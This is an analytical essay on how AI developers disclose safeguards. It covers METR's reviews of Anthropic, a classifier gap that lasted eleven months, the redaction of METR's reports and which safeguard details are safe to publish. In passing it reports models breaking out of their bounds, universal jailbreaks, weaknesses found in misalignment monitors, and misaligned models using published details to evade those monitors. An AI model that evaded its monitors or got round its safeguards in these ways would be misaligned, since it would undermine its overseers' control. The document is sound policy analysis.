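
METR reviewed two sections of the next risk report, with very different access for each. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report and called their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither, and its feedback did not change the conclusions. Mowshowitz wrote in a heading in thezvi that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that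 the risk was low.

Anthropic gave METR a private version of its Risk Report and extensive other data to review the section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models that existed on 15 July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi noted that METR published a longer report from the same investigation with some key findings redacted.

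The two parts of that verdict are compatible, because an early warning is useful only if it comes before the risk is high. But the disagreement matters in practice, because a company that believes it is still below the threshold has less reason to strengthen its safeguards yet. A reviewer who looked only at the "low" rating would miss this more urgent issue.

Neither review covers the report's section on chemical and biological weapons, where the classifiers against misuse matter most. METR's *Updates* lists its publications up to early November 2026 and includes no review of that section. Mowshowitz noted soon after the report came out that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the authority to request an external review but had not done so.

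Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in sharing evidence with METR for the pilot exercise behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the danger of AI agents operating without authorisation inside the companies that develop them. This exercise too was about misalignment, so readers who want to know how well the companies' public products resist attackers need direct tests.

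### What direct tests of safeguards add

Direct testing can show that a safeguard fails even if everything in the developer's documents is true. In March 2026, for example, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring and securing its internal AI agents, and had found several new vulnerabilities. In October, it reported that one person from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had tested OpenAI's misalignment monitoring for three weeks and had also found a number of new vulnerabilities.

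Even these small teams found unknown weaknesses at both companies, which suggests that the companies' own testing had missed a good deal. The risk from these weaknesses depends on how serious they were and how quickly the companies fixed them. Both exercises tested safeguards against the companies' own agents, and safeguards against malicious customers may have different weaknesses.

SecureBio tests safeguards against misuse. It asks developers for two versions of a model: one with safeguards on, as close as possible to the version they will release, and one without safety filters or safety training. A reader needs results from both to separate inherent risk from residual risk. SecureBio also commits to publishing which versions it had and to saying so if its access was inadequate.

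SecureBio takes several precautions against developers training their models to pass its tests. It keeps some tasks private and compares results on these with results on tasks it has shared. A model that does much better on the shared tasks may have learned the answers. SecureBio also marks its test files with distinctive strings of text to detect leaks, and gives developers only summary statistics so that they can't work on individual tasks.

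This secrecy makes the results more trustworthy but harder to interpret. For example, GPT-6 Astra answered some requests that SecureBio thought it should have refused. Publishing those requests would let readers judge how dangerous they were, but it would also reveal them to attackers and to developers preparing for the next test. SecureBio's policy is to withhold hazardous material and state whether the omissions affect its conclusions. Under that policy, it could still report how many of the requests fell into each level of severity.

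The UK AI Security Institute tested Claude Mythos 5 and published a report on unsanctioned behaviour by agents during that work. In its account of its own four incidents, Anthropic says it is standard to run cyber evaluations without the safeguards that ship with released models. Such tests measure inherent risk, so a government finding that a model can carry out an attack is not evidence that the public version would help with one. Readers need to know which safeguards were active during a test before they can draw conclusions about residual risk.

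### Who decides what a reviewer may publish

A reviewer with good access is of little use to the public if the developer can suppress the findings. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reported concern among researchers and evaluators that AI companies could influence reviews by restricting publication and controlling sensitive information.

Suppose ten reviewers examine a company, three reach unfavourable conclusions, and the company blocks two of those. The public sees eight reviews, of which one is unfavourable. Even if all eight are honest, together they are misleading. A veto therefore matters even when a company doesn't use it, as with METR's October review, because readers can't tell how many other reviews never appeared.

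Anthropic changed its terms for some reviewers in October 2026. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced that it had begun to give a METR team access similar to that of its employees. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) described a system with three levels:

- Evaluators at the lowest level carry out limited reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is at this level.
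- Those at the middle level receive more information and can publish without prior approval.
- Those at the highest level also get access equivalent to an employee's. So far, only METR has reached it.

Six people from METR have Anthropic company computers, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic's staff can talk to them much as they would to a colleague, except about customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted content.

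SecureBio's principles don't allow developers to redact results to hide poor performance or unfavourable findings. But if SecureBio needs Anthropic's approval to publish, Anthropic could in principle block a whole report even though it couldn't redact the unfavourable findings in it. Anthropic therefore gives SecureBio, which tests biological safeguards, less freedom to publish than the organisation that assesses misalignment.

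OpenAI has also promised to let third parties evaluate its models, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. To judge the value of these evaluations, readers would need to know the same terms from OpenAI: what the evaluators can see, who chooses and pays them, and whether the company can block or edit their conclusions. OpenAI's card for Astra does not name the four firms that attacked its safeguards, so readers can't check whether the firms are independent or look for their own reports.

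### From individual reviews to audits

METR and the company agree on the topics and access for each of METR's reviews. Brundage and colleagues propose a more systematic approach, which they call frontier AI auditing. Independent experts with secure access to non-public information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. Brundage and colleagues argue that publication alone can't replace these audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and need an expert to interpret them.

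An audit of this kind would examine the whole company as well as individual models. Brundage and colleagues warn against drawing conclusions about an entire organisation from tests of one component. To find Anthropic's classifier gap, for example, an auditor would have needed to trace every route by which people reached the model.

The proposal grades audits by four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence a reader can have in the conclusions. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system's properties. At higher levels, they take less for granted and examine more of the company's systems and decisions. At the highest level, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

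Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which they considered the best existing practice in January 2026, as a baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading companies to reach Level 2 soon, which would give auditors more access, rely less on the company's statements and assess its risks more broadly. METR's new access at Anthropic seems to be a step in that direction, although it covers only one evaluator at one company. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, so for now even a favourable audit cannot rule out that the company has hidden something important.

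Greater access also creates new risks. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to public models and later systematically probed its public-facing systems. METR believes they reached no sensitive information. An auditor that held secrets from several AI companies would be a much more attractive target. Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the auditors, on the company's premises. Anthropic's arrangement with METR is similar, since the six METR staff use Anthropic's equipment and the rest of METR is kept out of their work.

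Payment is a harder problem, because an auditor that depends on a developer for income has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no single fee depends on the result. SecureBio sometimes asks companies to cover its costs, discloses whether it received funding, and refuses any payment contingent on its findings. Brundage and colleagues also propose standard contract terms, to stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and AI companies. They call for urgent work on other ways to pay for audits.

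Some of the paper's many contributors work for organisations that evaluate or certify technology, such as METR and UL Solutions, and so stand to gain from greater demand for audits. But the paper also proposes a check on such organisations, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. It would be modelled on the US body that oversees the auditors of public companies.

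## Does a system card stay accurate after release?

A system card describes a model's safeguards as the developer understands them at release. People may use the model for months afterward, and in that time the developer may discover that a safeguard never worked as described, or may change one. In August 2026, for example, Anthropic disclosed that it had mistakenly left its biological classifiers off one access route for eleven months and had loosened another classifier on purpose.

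### Eleven months without biological classifiers

Anthropic, like other AI developers, pays large numbers of people to talk to its models and rate the answers. These contractors work for outside vendors and use human-feedback platforms. In May 2025, Anthropic deployed its first models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's coverage of the company's August risk report, those classifiers did not run on any human-feedback traffic until April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access during that time and generated about 133 million exchanges.

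The cause was a software flag that Anthropic intended only for internal use. Traffic with this flag skipped both blocking and logging, so reviewers received no record of suspicious conversations. The missing logs may explain why the gap lasted so long. If the classifiers had kept logging, someone would probably have noticed a growing list of harmful requests that hadn't been blocked.

Anthropic also relied on the vendors to screen the contractors, and many vendors had no process that could stop even attackers with limited resources. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the model. In a footnote, Anthropic conceded that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of the vendors, and that a red-teaming role would have been enough. Stronger classifiers on the main product would not have stopped that attacker, just as they would not have stopped those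 on the uncovered route in the earlier worked example.

The Next Web reports that the gap ended in April but does not explain how Anthropic discovered it or what the company changed. A gap found in a routine check is more reassuring than one found by luck.

The same platforms had a second failure. In April, an outsider told Anthropic about a flaw that a few contractors had used to obtain an Anthropic API key. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of the report, but the route had been open for several weeks. For about two of those weeks, it gave access to Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, with no classifiers blocking biological content. A card that reported only the 90-minute response time would omit most of the exposure.

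### What the review of old conversations could rule out

Without logs, Anthropic had to go back to the raw transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent in the affected period, and the model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams on the same infrastructure and 378 from red-teaming, leaving 62 others. Staff read all 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

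The review is good evidence against blatant misuse by ordinary contractors, but weaker evidence against misuse by red-teamers. In a footnote, Anthropic names a red-teaming job as a way to gain access, and an attacker with that job would have left transcripts that looked like red-teaming. Staff read 30 of the 378 transcripts that fit that description. Even if none of the 30 was concerning, the 95% upper confidence bound would be about 9% of the 378, or roughly 35 concerning transcripts. At five minutes each, one person could read the other 348 in about 29 hours.

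The shortness of the conversations is also only partly reassuring, because contractors averaged more than 2,600 exchanges each and could have spread a project over many short conversations. The whole review depends on how well Sonnet 5 recognises disguised requests, which Anthropic could measure by planting examples among the transcripts.

Anthropic nevertheless raised its estimate of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. It had rated that risk "very low but not negligible" in February, and now considers it to have been low at the time. The company was mainly worried about the rest of its safeguards, and wrote that similar problems it did not know about now seemed more likely.

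Zvi Mowshowitz wrote on his blog, thezvi, that if someone told him they had got round the classifiers, he would see a good chance that they had found a route with no classifiers rather than a jailbreak. This is a sensible inference, and hours of red-teaming on the main product can't measure the risk that such routes exist.

The August report also corrected Anthropic's beliefs about how it had trained its models. Developers try not to reward a model for what it writes in its chain of thought, because the model may learn to write reasoning that looks good instead of revealing its plans. Anthropic had several times believed it had removed almost all the errors that exposed this reasoning to the reward calculation, only to find more. It now estimates that the reasoning was exposed in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and 0.2% for Opus 4.6. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic believes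 this substantially damaged its ability to monitor Mythos Preview by reading its reasoning. A card can therefore be wrong about a safeguard from the day it is released, even if the developer wrote it in good faith.

### What earlier documents had said about coverage

In October 2024, Anthropic published a non-binding plan for these safeguards, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026). General access would come with the standard safeguards. Partners who needed exceptions would first go through "enhanced due diligence", in which Anthropic would judge their trustworthiness and the benefits of their work. This vetting would compensate for the weaker safeguards those partners received.

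The February 2026 risk report gave a similar impression. Anthropic described it as covering all of the company's activities, including models that it ran only internally. The summary listed real-time classifiers and "manual vetting of users with classifier guard exemptions" among the protections. A reader would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic had vetted everyone who was exempt from the classifiers. In fact, tens of thousands of people were exempt by accident, and other companies had vetted them. Anthropic later acknowledged that the February report had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a source of risk.

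The gap was even less likely to appear in the system cards, because Anthropic described its safeguards more fully in the risk report.

However, a list of every route to the model, with a test result for each, might have made a reader suspicious. Here is an invented example, in which only the number of contractors comes from the real case:

| Access route | People with access | Who vets them | Do classifiers block? | Last test with a harmful request |
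|---|---|---|---|---|
| App and programming interface | General public | Nobody | Yes | Yesterday |
| Exempt partners | 200 | Developer | No, by agreement | Not applicable |
| Human-feedback platforms | 50,000 | Outside vendors | Yes, by design | Never |
| Outside safety testers | 40 | Developer | Depends on the test | Last month |

The word "never" would have led readers to ask why. The test is easy to run, since the developer only has to send a request that the classifier should block and check that it does. Publishing the number of detections per million conversations on each route would also help. Red-teamers were writing harmful biological requests on the feedback platforms, so a count of zero there would have been very strange.

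This list has to include the developer's own staff. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes controls the company is building to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards. That mistake is similar to the one on the feedback platforms, since in both cases an internal exemption applies more widely than anyone intended.

### When a developer loosens a safeguard on purpose

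Most changes to safeguards are deliberate. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a classifier that blocked almost all biology questions, because it judged that the model could give significant help to someone developing a biological weapon. When the classifier triggers, a less capable model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a fallback. The company knew this would frustrate people with harmless questions, but it chose a crude classifier over delaying the whole model by weeks or months.

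On 7 August 2026, Anthropic announced a narrower classifier. Fable 5 can now help people interpret lab results, understand symptoms and learn biology, and it gives healthcare workers more support with clinical tasks. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to the weaker model, Opus 5. To make the change, Anthropic rewrote the rules that define blocked and allowed content, asked internal and external experts for comments, produced new training data and retrained the classifier.

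Anthropic reported that fallbacks on biology fell by about 85% in its testing. It wrote only one thing about the risk, which was that it had verified that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful and dual-use research. A reader can't work out from these two statements how much the protection changed. Suppose, for illustration, that the old classifier caught 1,000 requests, 20 of them dangerous, and the new one catches 150 of the same requests. Fallbacks fall by 85% whichever 150 it catches. If the 150 include all 20 dangerous requests, users get far fewer fallbacks with no loss of safety, but if they include only 10, the new classifier misses half of the dangerous requests that the old one caught.

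A reader could tell these cases apart if Anthropic published the recall of both classifiers on the same set of harmful requests, with results for dangerous requests disguised as clinical or educational ones. The disguised requests matter most because Anthropic has begun allowing clinical and educational topics.

The announcement is still much better than a silent change because it includes a date, examples on each side of the new line and the reason for moving it. But it appeared as a product announcement, so someone who relied on Fable 5's launch card would have figures for a classifier that Anthropic no longer uses.

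### The argument against tying disclosure to releases

In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research argued that laws and voluntary norms should not require developers to publish safety information before they can release a model. His first reason was that AI companies are often in a great rush to release models, so staff are under pressure to finish anything that blocks a release on time, even if quality suffers. Safety researchers then spend their time meeting the deadline instead of doing their best work.

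Greenblatt also thought most of the risk probably comes from the use of models inside AI companies. By the time a model is public, the company has very likely been using it for a while, and someone could already have stolen it. Disclosure at release may therefore come too late, and it may encourage people to act as though a model is safe until the public can use it. Models that are never released would not be disclosed, although they may be far more capable than the public ones.

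Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that Anthropic had an internal model, Model 2, that appeared more powerful than its best Mythos model. Outsiders learned of Model 2 from the August risk report. If Anthropic published safety information only with releases, it might have published nothing about this model.

Greenblatt preferred quarterly disclosure or, failing that, disclosure within some period of a release, such as a month. He would add a rule for models that a company has used internally for some time and that are clearly more capable than its public ones. He did not want to require disclosure before internal use begins, because this would make the rush worse and companies would resist it.

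He acknowledged that between regular reports, outsiders have to treat evidence about an older model as evidence about a newer one. He considered this acceptable if progress is fairly slow and continuous, and if safeguards are strong enough for the models the company might train in the next several months, ideally six. If AI research sped up greatly, reports would have to become more frequent.

However, regular deadlines can also cause haste. In 2024, Anthropic finished a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline, then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work. The August risk report was also written under time pressure. Anthropic had an instance of Mythos 5 review part of the draft, and the review criticised one section as more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that two of them would have been worth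 addressing in more detail if it had had more time.

Greenblatt's argument is also stronger for internal risks than for misuse by the public. An ordinary attacker gets access on the day of release, so if the report came three months later, outsiders couldn't judge the safeguards until then. Customers need the information when they decide whether to use a model. Before release, a developer can also postpone if the evidence is bad, which matters most for open-weight models because nobody can recall the copies after people have downloaded them.

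These are good reasons to keep publishing a card at release, but it can be short and cover just the new model and its safeguards. Broader questions, such as how the company protects its internal systems, can wait for a report that does not delay a launch.

### Ways to keep the public record current

The table shows how each form of disclosure would have handled Anthropic's two cases. Charnock and colleagues proposed the rule in the fourth row for internal models, and the table applies it to public ones.

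| Disclosure | When it appears | Fable 5's new classifier | The human-feedback gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| System card | At release | Too early | Not yet known |
| Updated card | After a change or correction | Within days | After discovery |
| Periodic risk report | Every three to six months | In the next report | Missed in February, reported in August |
| 90-day or significant-change rule | After a significant change, and at least every 90 days | Soon after the change | After discovery, though about three routine reports would have come first |
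| Incident report | After something goes wrong | Not an incident | After discovery |

No publication schedule would have revealed the gap before someone at Anthropic found it. Regular reports help only if preparing them makes the company recheck its safeguards, for example by testing every access route. If staff copy the list of safeguards from the previous report, they will repeat any mistakes in it.

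Updated cards are easy to find because readers already know where to look. But a developer could replace a figure without notice, and then nobody could tell what the card used to contain. Anthropic's policy page has a good format for avoiding this. It lists the versions of the Responsible Scaling Policy with their dates and, for many of them, a copy that marks the changes. The policy went from version 3.0 to version 3.4 between February and July 2026. A system card could have a similar history, with a line for each change to a safeguard and a correction notice on any claim that turned out to be false.

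Periodic risk reports can cover the whole company, including its unreleased models, but they can be out of date when they appear. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to providing information on the safety of its models "at the time of publication", but the August risk report, published on 14 August, covers the period up to 15 July. Anthropic changed Fable 5's classifier between those dates.

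The standard for judging a risk can also change between two reports, and readers who compare them need to know when it has. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons covered models that could "significantly help" an attacker. In May, Anthropic changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The August report accepts that Anthropic's models may give attackers significant help, but concludes that they do not meet the new threshold. Mowshowitz considered the new wording reasonable for the main scenario, but worried that it left out other ways a model could help.

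Anthropic's policy has also required updates between risk reports. *Anthropic did not publish a "risk discussion" of Mythos when required* quotes the rules from before the May revision. When Anthropic publicly deployed a model significantly more capable than those in the latest risk report, it had to discuss how the model changed the report's analysis. For certain internal models, it had 30 days to do so. The post argues that Anthropic did not publish one of these discussions when required. Anthropic did publish its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Mythos Preview on 7 April, but that document concerned the model's own unwanted actions, so readers would have to look elsewhere for information about biological classifiers.

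Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on internal models whenever their use changes significantly, or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They define a significant change by pointing to a proposal that developers update a report when something invalidates their published safety case. Routine reports could then be short and mostly reaffirm the earlier argument, while a large jump in capability would call for a full report. They admit that the rule depends on developers noticing their own changes, and that frequent changes might tempt them to rush reports or file them improperly.

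For public models, new discoveries should trigger an update, as changes do. In the months before April 2026, Anthropic learned something new about the human-feedback platforms, although the platforms themselves had not changed significantly. The discovery invalidated the claim that Anthropic had vetted every exempt user, so this rule would have required an update soon afterwards. Readers instead waited about four months.

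Incident reports are usually the fastest of these documents, so they can be incomplete. When Anthropic disclosed three break-ins by its models in July 2026, its search of old transcripts had missed a fourth. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it had left the search to AI agents partly to disclose the incidents quickly. In a follow-up letter, a member of the US Congress complained that Anthropic had not fully answered whether it could confirm that there were no other incidents (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

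An early incident report that turns out to be incomplete is better than a complete one months later, as long as the developer states what it has searched and corrects the report when it finds more. Some laws now set deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which makes preliminary reports more likely. Developers could number the versions of each report and say in the first one when they expect to finish the search.

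## Which safeguard details are unsafe or costly to publish?

Attackers can read anything a developer publishes about its safeguards. If a system card states that a classifier does not run on the company's batch service, customers can judge the risk better, but attackers also learn which product to try first. Developers therefore have reasons to withhold some details, sometimes to protect the public and sometimes mainly to protect the company.

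### The case for secrecy

An attacker may need only one weakness, and nobody can take back a published description of it. Most readers of a system card lack the skills to find a flaw in a classifier, and the few who have them could study the details under a confidentiality agreement. Private review can work well. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic and OpenAI gave the British and American governments' AI institutes access to non-public versions of their classifiers. The institutes found weaknesses, including universal jailbreaks, and the companies used the findings to strengthen their safeguards.

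Charnock and colleagues also note that misaligned models might use published details to evade the measures that constrain them. Models learn from public text, so a detailed description of a monitor could end up in the training data of a model that monitor will later check.

In biology, publishing evidence about safeguards can be hazardous. A complete list of the requests a classifier should block would roughly outline the steps towards a weapon. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting biological evaluations warns of information hazards and also of "attention hazards", which arise when a report makes people aware of a kind of misuse they had not considered.

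Publishing safeguard details can also harm the company. Competitors may learn about its methods, and evidence of weak safeguards may damage its reputation or attract regulators. If someone later sues over a harm, a card that admits to a known gap could help the plaintiff. These risks also matter to the public if they change what the company does. Charnock and colleagues mention the concern that pressure to publish could discourage developers from examining their own practices too closely. For example, a developer might avoid testing an access route so that it has no bad result to disclose.

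### Kerckhoffs's principle and its limits

Security engineers have long argued against relying on secret designs. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published rules for military ciphers, one of which was that a cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains its design. Only the key, a short piece of information that users can easily change, has to stay secret. Designs leak through former employees, captured equipment and patient study, and replacing a design takes far longer than replacing a key. An open design also lets outsiders find mistakes that its makers missed.

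Part of this applies directly to AI safeguards. Employees change jobs, and contractors and outside testers learn how the systems work, so a developer should assume that serious attackers know the general design. A developer should not rely much on a safeguard that would fail as soon as someone described it.

However, a classifier has no secret key. Someone who knows every detail of a modern cipher may still have to search among 2¹²⁸ possible keys, and a wrong guess gives no hint about the right one. A classifier depends on a learned boundary between harmful and harmless requests, and anyone with access can learn a little about that boundary from each request it blocks or allows. The developer can't replace the boundary in minutes, as they could a key, because that takes new training and testing. Even a good classifier will miss some harmful requests, so details of its design can shorten an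 attacker's search for them.

But people can probe a classifier, so keeping its details secret also achieves less. An attacker can learn from a few blocked requests that the classifier exists and roughly which subjects it covers, so leaving those facts out of the card mostly inconveniences honest readers.

A developer can therefore ask how much time a given detail would save an attacker. In the earlier example based on Clymer and colleagues' method, an attacker needed 150 days, 90 of them to evade the safeguards. Only 5 of 100 attackers would persist for 150 days, and 1 would be expected to succeed. If a published detail halved the evasion time, the total would fall to 105 days. If 15 attackers would persist for that long, the expected number of successes would rise to 3. A detail that saved one day would barely change the expected number of successes.

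The time a published detail saves attackers also depends on how the developer responds to probing. If the developer bans accounts quickly and makes new ones hard to open, attackers learn slowly by probing, so a published detail saves them more time and secrecy is more useful to the developer.

### Six kinds of detail, from least to most sensitive

Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape a model's behaviour, from safeguards, which catch specific violations by hostile users or misaligned models. Under this distinction, a classifier is a safeguard, while training a model on a written set of principles is an alignment practice. Refusal training is also an alignment practice, although most developers list it among their safeguards. Charnock and colleagues argue that information about alignment practices generally won't reveal specific vulnerabilities, but details of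 a classifier or monitoring system might.

This division is a useful start, but the amount of detail matters at least as much. A list of subjects that refusal training neglected would help an attacker, but knowing only that a company uses an output classifier would not. The table ranks six kinds of safeguard detail by how much they would help an attacker.

| Detail | What an attacker gains | What other readers gain | Reasonable treatment |
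|---|---|---|---|
| Existence of a safeguard | Almost nothing | A starting point for judging the risk | Publish |
| Overall recall | Little, since an average does not identify the misses | An estimate of the safeguard's strength | Publish with the false-positive rate |
| Recall by category | The weakest subject | Whether the weakest subject is also the most dangerous | Publish for broad categories; show finer ones to assessors |
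| Coverage gaps | A way round the safeguard, if they can reach it | Whether the test results apply to every user | Publish the kind of route, its share of traffic and any substitute protection |
| Thresholds | How far they can go before the system reacts | Little beyond the results at the current setting | Withhold exact values; report changes and their effects |
| Unpatched weaknesses | A working bypass | Whether the verdict still holds | Withhold the method; publish the number, severity and age |

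Recall figures for broad categories are fairly safe to publish because most attackers already have a goal. Someone who wants to break into a bank won't switch to biology just because the biology classifier has lower recall. Figures for finer categories can be riskier. If a card gave recall for each dangerous pathogen, an attacker willing to use any of them could choose the one with the lowest recall.

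Coverage gaps are the hardest details to handle, because knowing about them helps both outside readers and attackers. Whether a gap is safe to publish depends largely on whether another protection covers it. A developer can safely disclose that vetted laboratories use a model without its classifiers, because an attacker would still have to pass the vetting or steal an account. An accidental gap that nothing else covers is an unpatched weakness, and is unsafe to publish until the developer closes it. If a developer has deliberately left a gap open but can't disclose it because anyone could use it, the gap is probably too dangerous to leave open.

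The thresholds in the table are settings such as the score at which a classifier blocks an answer or the number of flags that leads to a ban. They differ from the capability thresholds in a safety framework, which are public commitments that outsiders need to know to judge whether the developer has kept them.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

The Forum's brief sorts information from biological evaluations by who should see it. It is based on expert discussions among the Forum's member companies and covers tests such as benchmarks, red-teaming and trials of people working with a model.

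| Tier | Audience | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question, general methods, participants' backgrounds, main findings, limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, selected researchers and other developers | Full threat models, detailed methods and analysis, techniques for improving the model's performance |
| 3 | Parties who need the information to deal with the risk | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test sets |

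By default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that sharing it won't create a hazard. Test results can change how widely a detail should be shared. For instance, evaluators would normally name the models they tested, but they should not draw attention to one that is unusually good at producing harmful information and has inadequate safeguards. If that model is already publicly available, the Forum accepts naming it despite the added hazard, because outside security experts can then help to reduce the risk.

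The public tier includes general risk levels before and after mitigation, which are close to inherent and residual risk. A developer that follows the brief can therefore publish its verdict on residual risk and the main findings behind it. OpenAI showed its three biological scenarios for GPT-6 Astra only to selected reviewers, which fits the second tier.

The brief is less helpful for the most dangerous models. It reports that some experts want more transparency when a developer claims that a model lacks a dangerous capability. When a model has crossed a capability threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish only something like the overall risk level. Withholding the details of the capability makes sense, but once a model is capable of serious harm, the residual risk depends on its safeguards, so readers need more evidence about those than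 before. Most of that evidence, such as a recall of 94% on biology requests, is not hazardous in the same way because it doesn't teach readers any biology.

The member companies also have a commercial interest in which details are made public, as they would bear the costs of disclosure. The Forum acknowledges that many experts wanted techniques for improving a model's performance to be public, but the group did not reach a consensus, so these techniques went into the second tier. The brief suggests publishing a less specific version, such as the number of hours that evaluators spent. The same compromise would suit red-teaming of safeguards, because knowing the hours spent helps readers a great deal and barely helps attackers.

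### Publishing after a fix

Some information is dangerous only for a time. The Forum recommends keeping a specific vulnerability private at first and sharing it more widely once the developer has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. Software companies and security researchers have long had similar arrangements, often with a 90-day limit. Without a time limit, a developer could keep a weakness secret indefinitely by never fixing it.

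Twelve months is a long time for an AI model, though. Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026 and released Opus 5.5 in September. Someone who learned of a serious weakness in Opus 5 a year after its discovery would probably have already stopped using the model. A developer could instead disclose immediately that an unresolved weakness exists and how severe it is, then give more detail after fixing it.

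A fix is also less final for a classifier than for ordinary software, because retraining against one bypass may leave similar ones open. A full description of the bypass could therefore help attackers even after the fix. The date, the severity, how long the weakness was open and any retest result are safer to publish than the method, and readers need them to judge the developer's response.

A coverage gap is easier to disclose once it is closed, because the route now has the safeguard. The Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Anthropic 11 месяцев принимала чаты с отключёнными фильтрами биооружия* (2026) that Anthropic disclosed the gap in its biological classifiers on 14 August 2026. Anthropic had closed the gap about four months earlier, so the danger of pointing attackers to an open route can explain little of the wait. It may have had other reasons, such as the time it took to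 review the old conversations.

### Redaction with an outside check

A developer can also publish a document with sensitive passages removed, as some laws allow, and show the full version to an outside reviewer, who then reports whether the missing passages change the conclusion. For its March 2026 review of Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) received a version with five passages that were missing from the public one. In its report on four AI companies' internal agents, METR stated that, except where it noted otherwise, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. A reader who trusts METR can therefore largely ignore those redactions.

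However, the check covers only what the developer marks as removed, not material left out from the start, which readers may never suspect is missing. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, published after Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, notes that Anthropic had not asked METR to comment on any specific redactions. But the risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, including internal tests and monitoring, and METR did not review whether leaving this out was appropriate.

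### METR's November 2026 report on Anthropic

Redactions mattered far more in a report METR published on 5 November 2026, after its staff had spent 11 weeks investigating how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. On the same day, METR published a separate review of a section of Anthropic's August risk report. The 11-week investigation did not concern safeguards against misuse, but it is a good test of how much readers can learn from a heavily redacted report.

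According to the passages quoted on thezvi, Anthropic gave METR benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and computing power, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key staff. The interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics, and Anthropic refused a small number of requests for data.

According to METR's summary of the redactions, reposted in German in uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could publish its overall conclusions about risk and disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether METR's findings depended substantially on the redacted material. Anthropic can redact less under its later terms for METR's embedded staff.

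METR submitted a full report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic used its right to redact most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic also removed the detailed description of the data METR had seen, so the public version has only a summary. METR added a table of the key evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they concealed.

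The public could still read METR's main conclusion, that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times. One important piece of evidence was also public, an estimate that benchmark scores had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The conclusion was awkward for Anthropic because its chief executive had just called for a slower pace, so its publication suggests that the company did not use the redactions to hide bad news.

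METR found no significant bottleneck that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but its understanding of the possible bottlenecks had changed several times as it received more detailed information. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic redacted the analysis of these bottlenecks. Readers therefore had to take much of the explanation on trust, and they can't judge how likely it is that further information would have changed METR's understanding again.

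Much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. An outside check works well for confirming a figure, but it is a weaker substitute for publication when experts who have seen everything still disagree about what the evidence means. The Indian Express quotes METR as acknowledging that the public has to rely on METR's judgement "much more than would be ideal".

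Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said that the details of what drives the speed-up are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them could show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR is worried about. The second reason is serious, but both favour redacting the same material, so outsiders can't tell how much Anthropic would have removed for safety alone. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public later that month.

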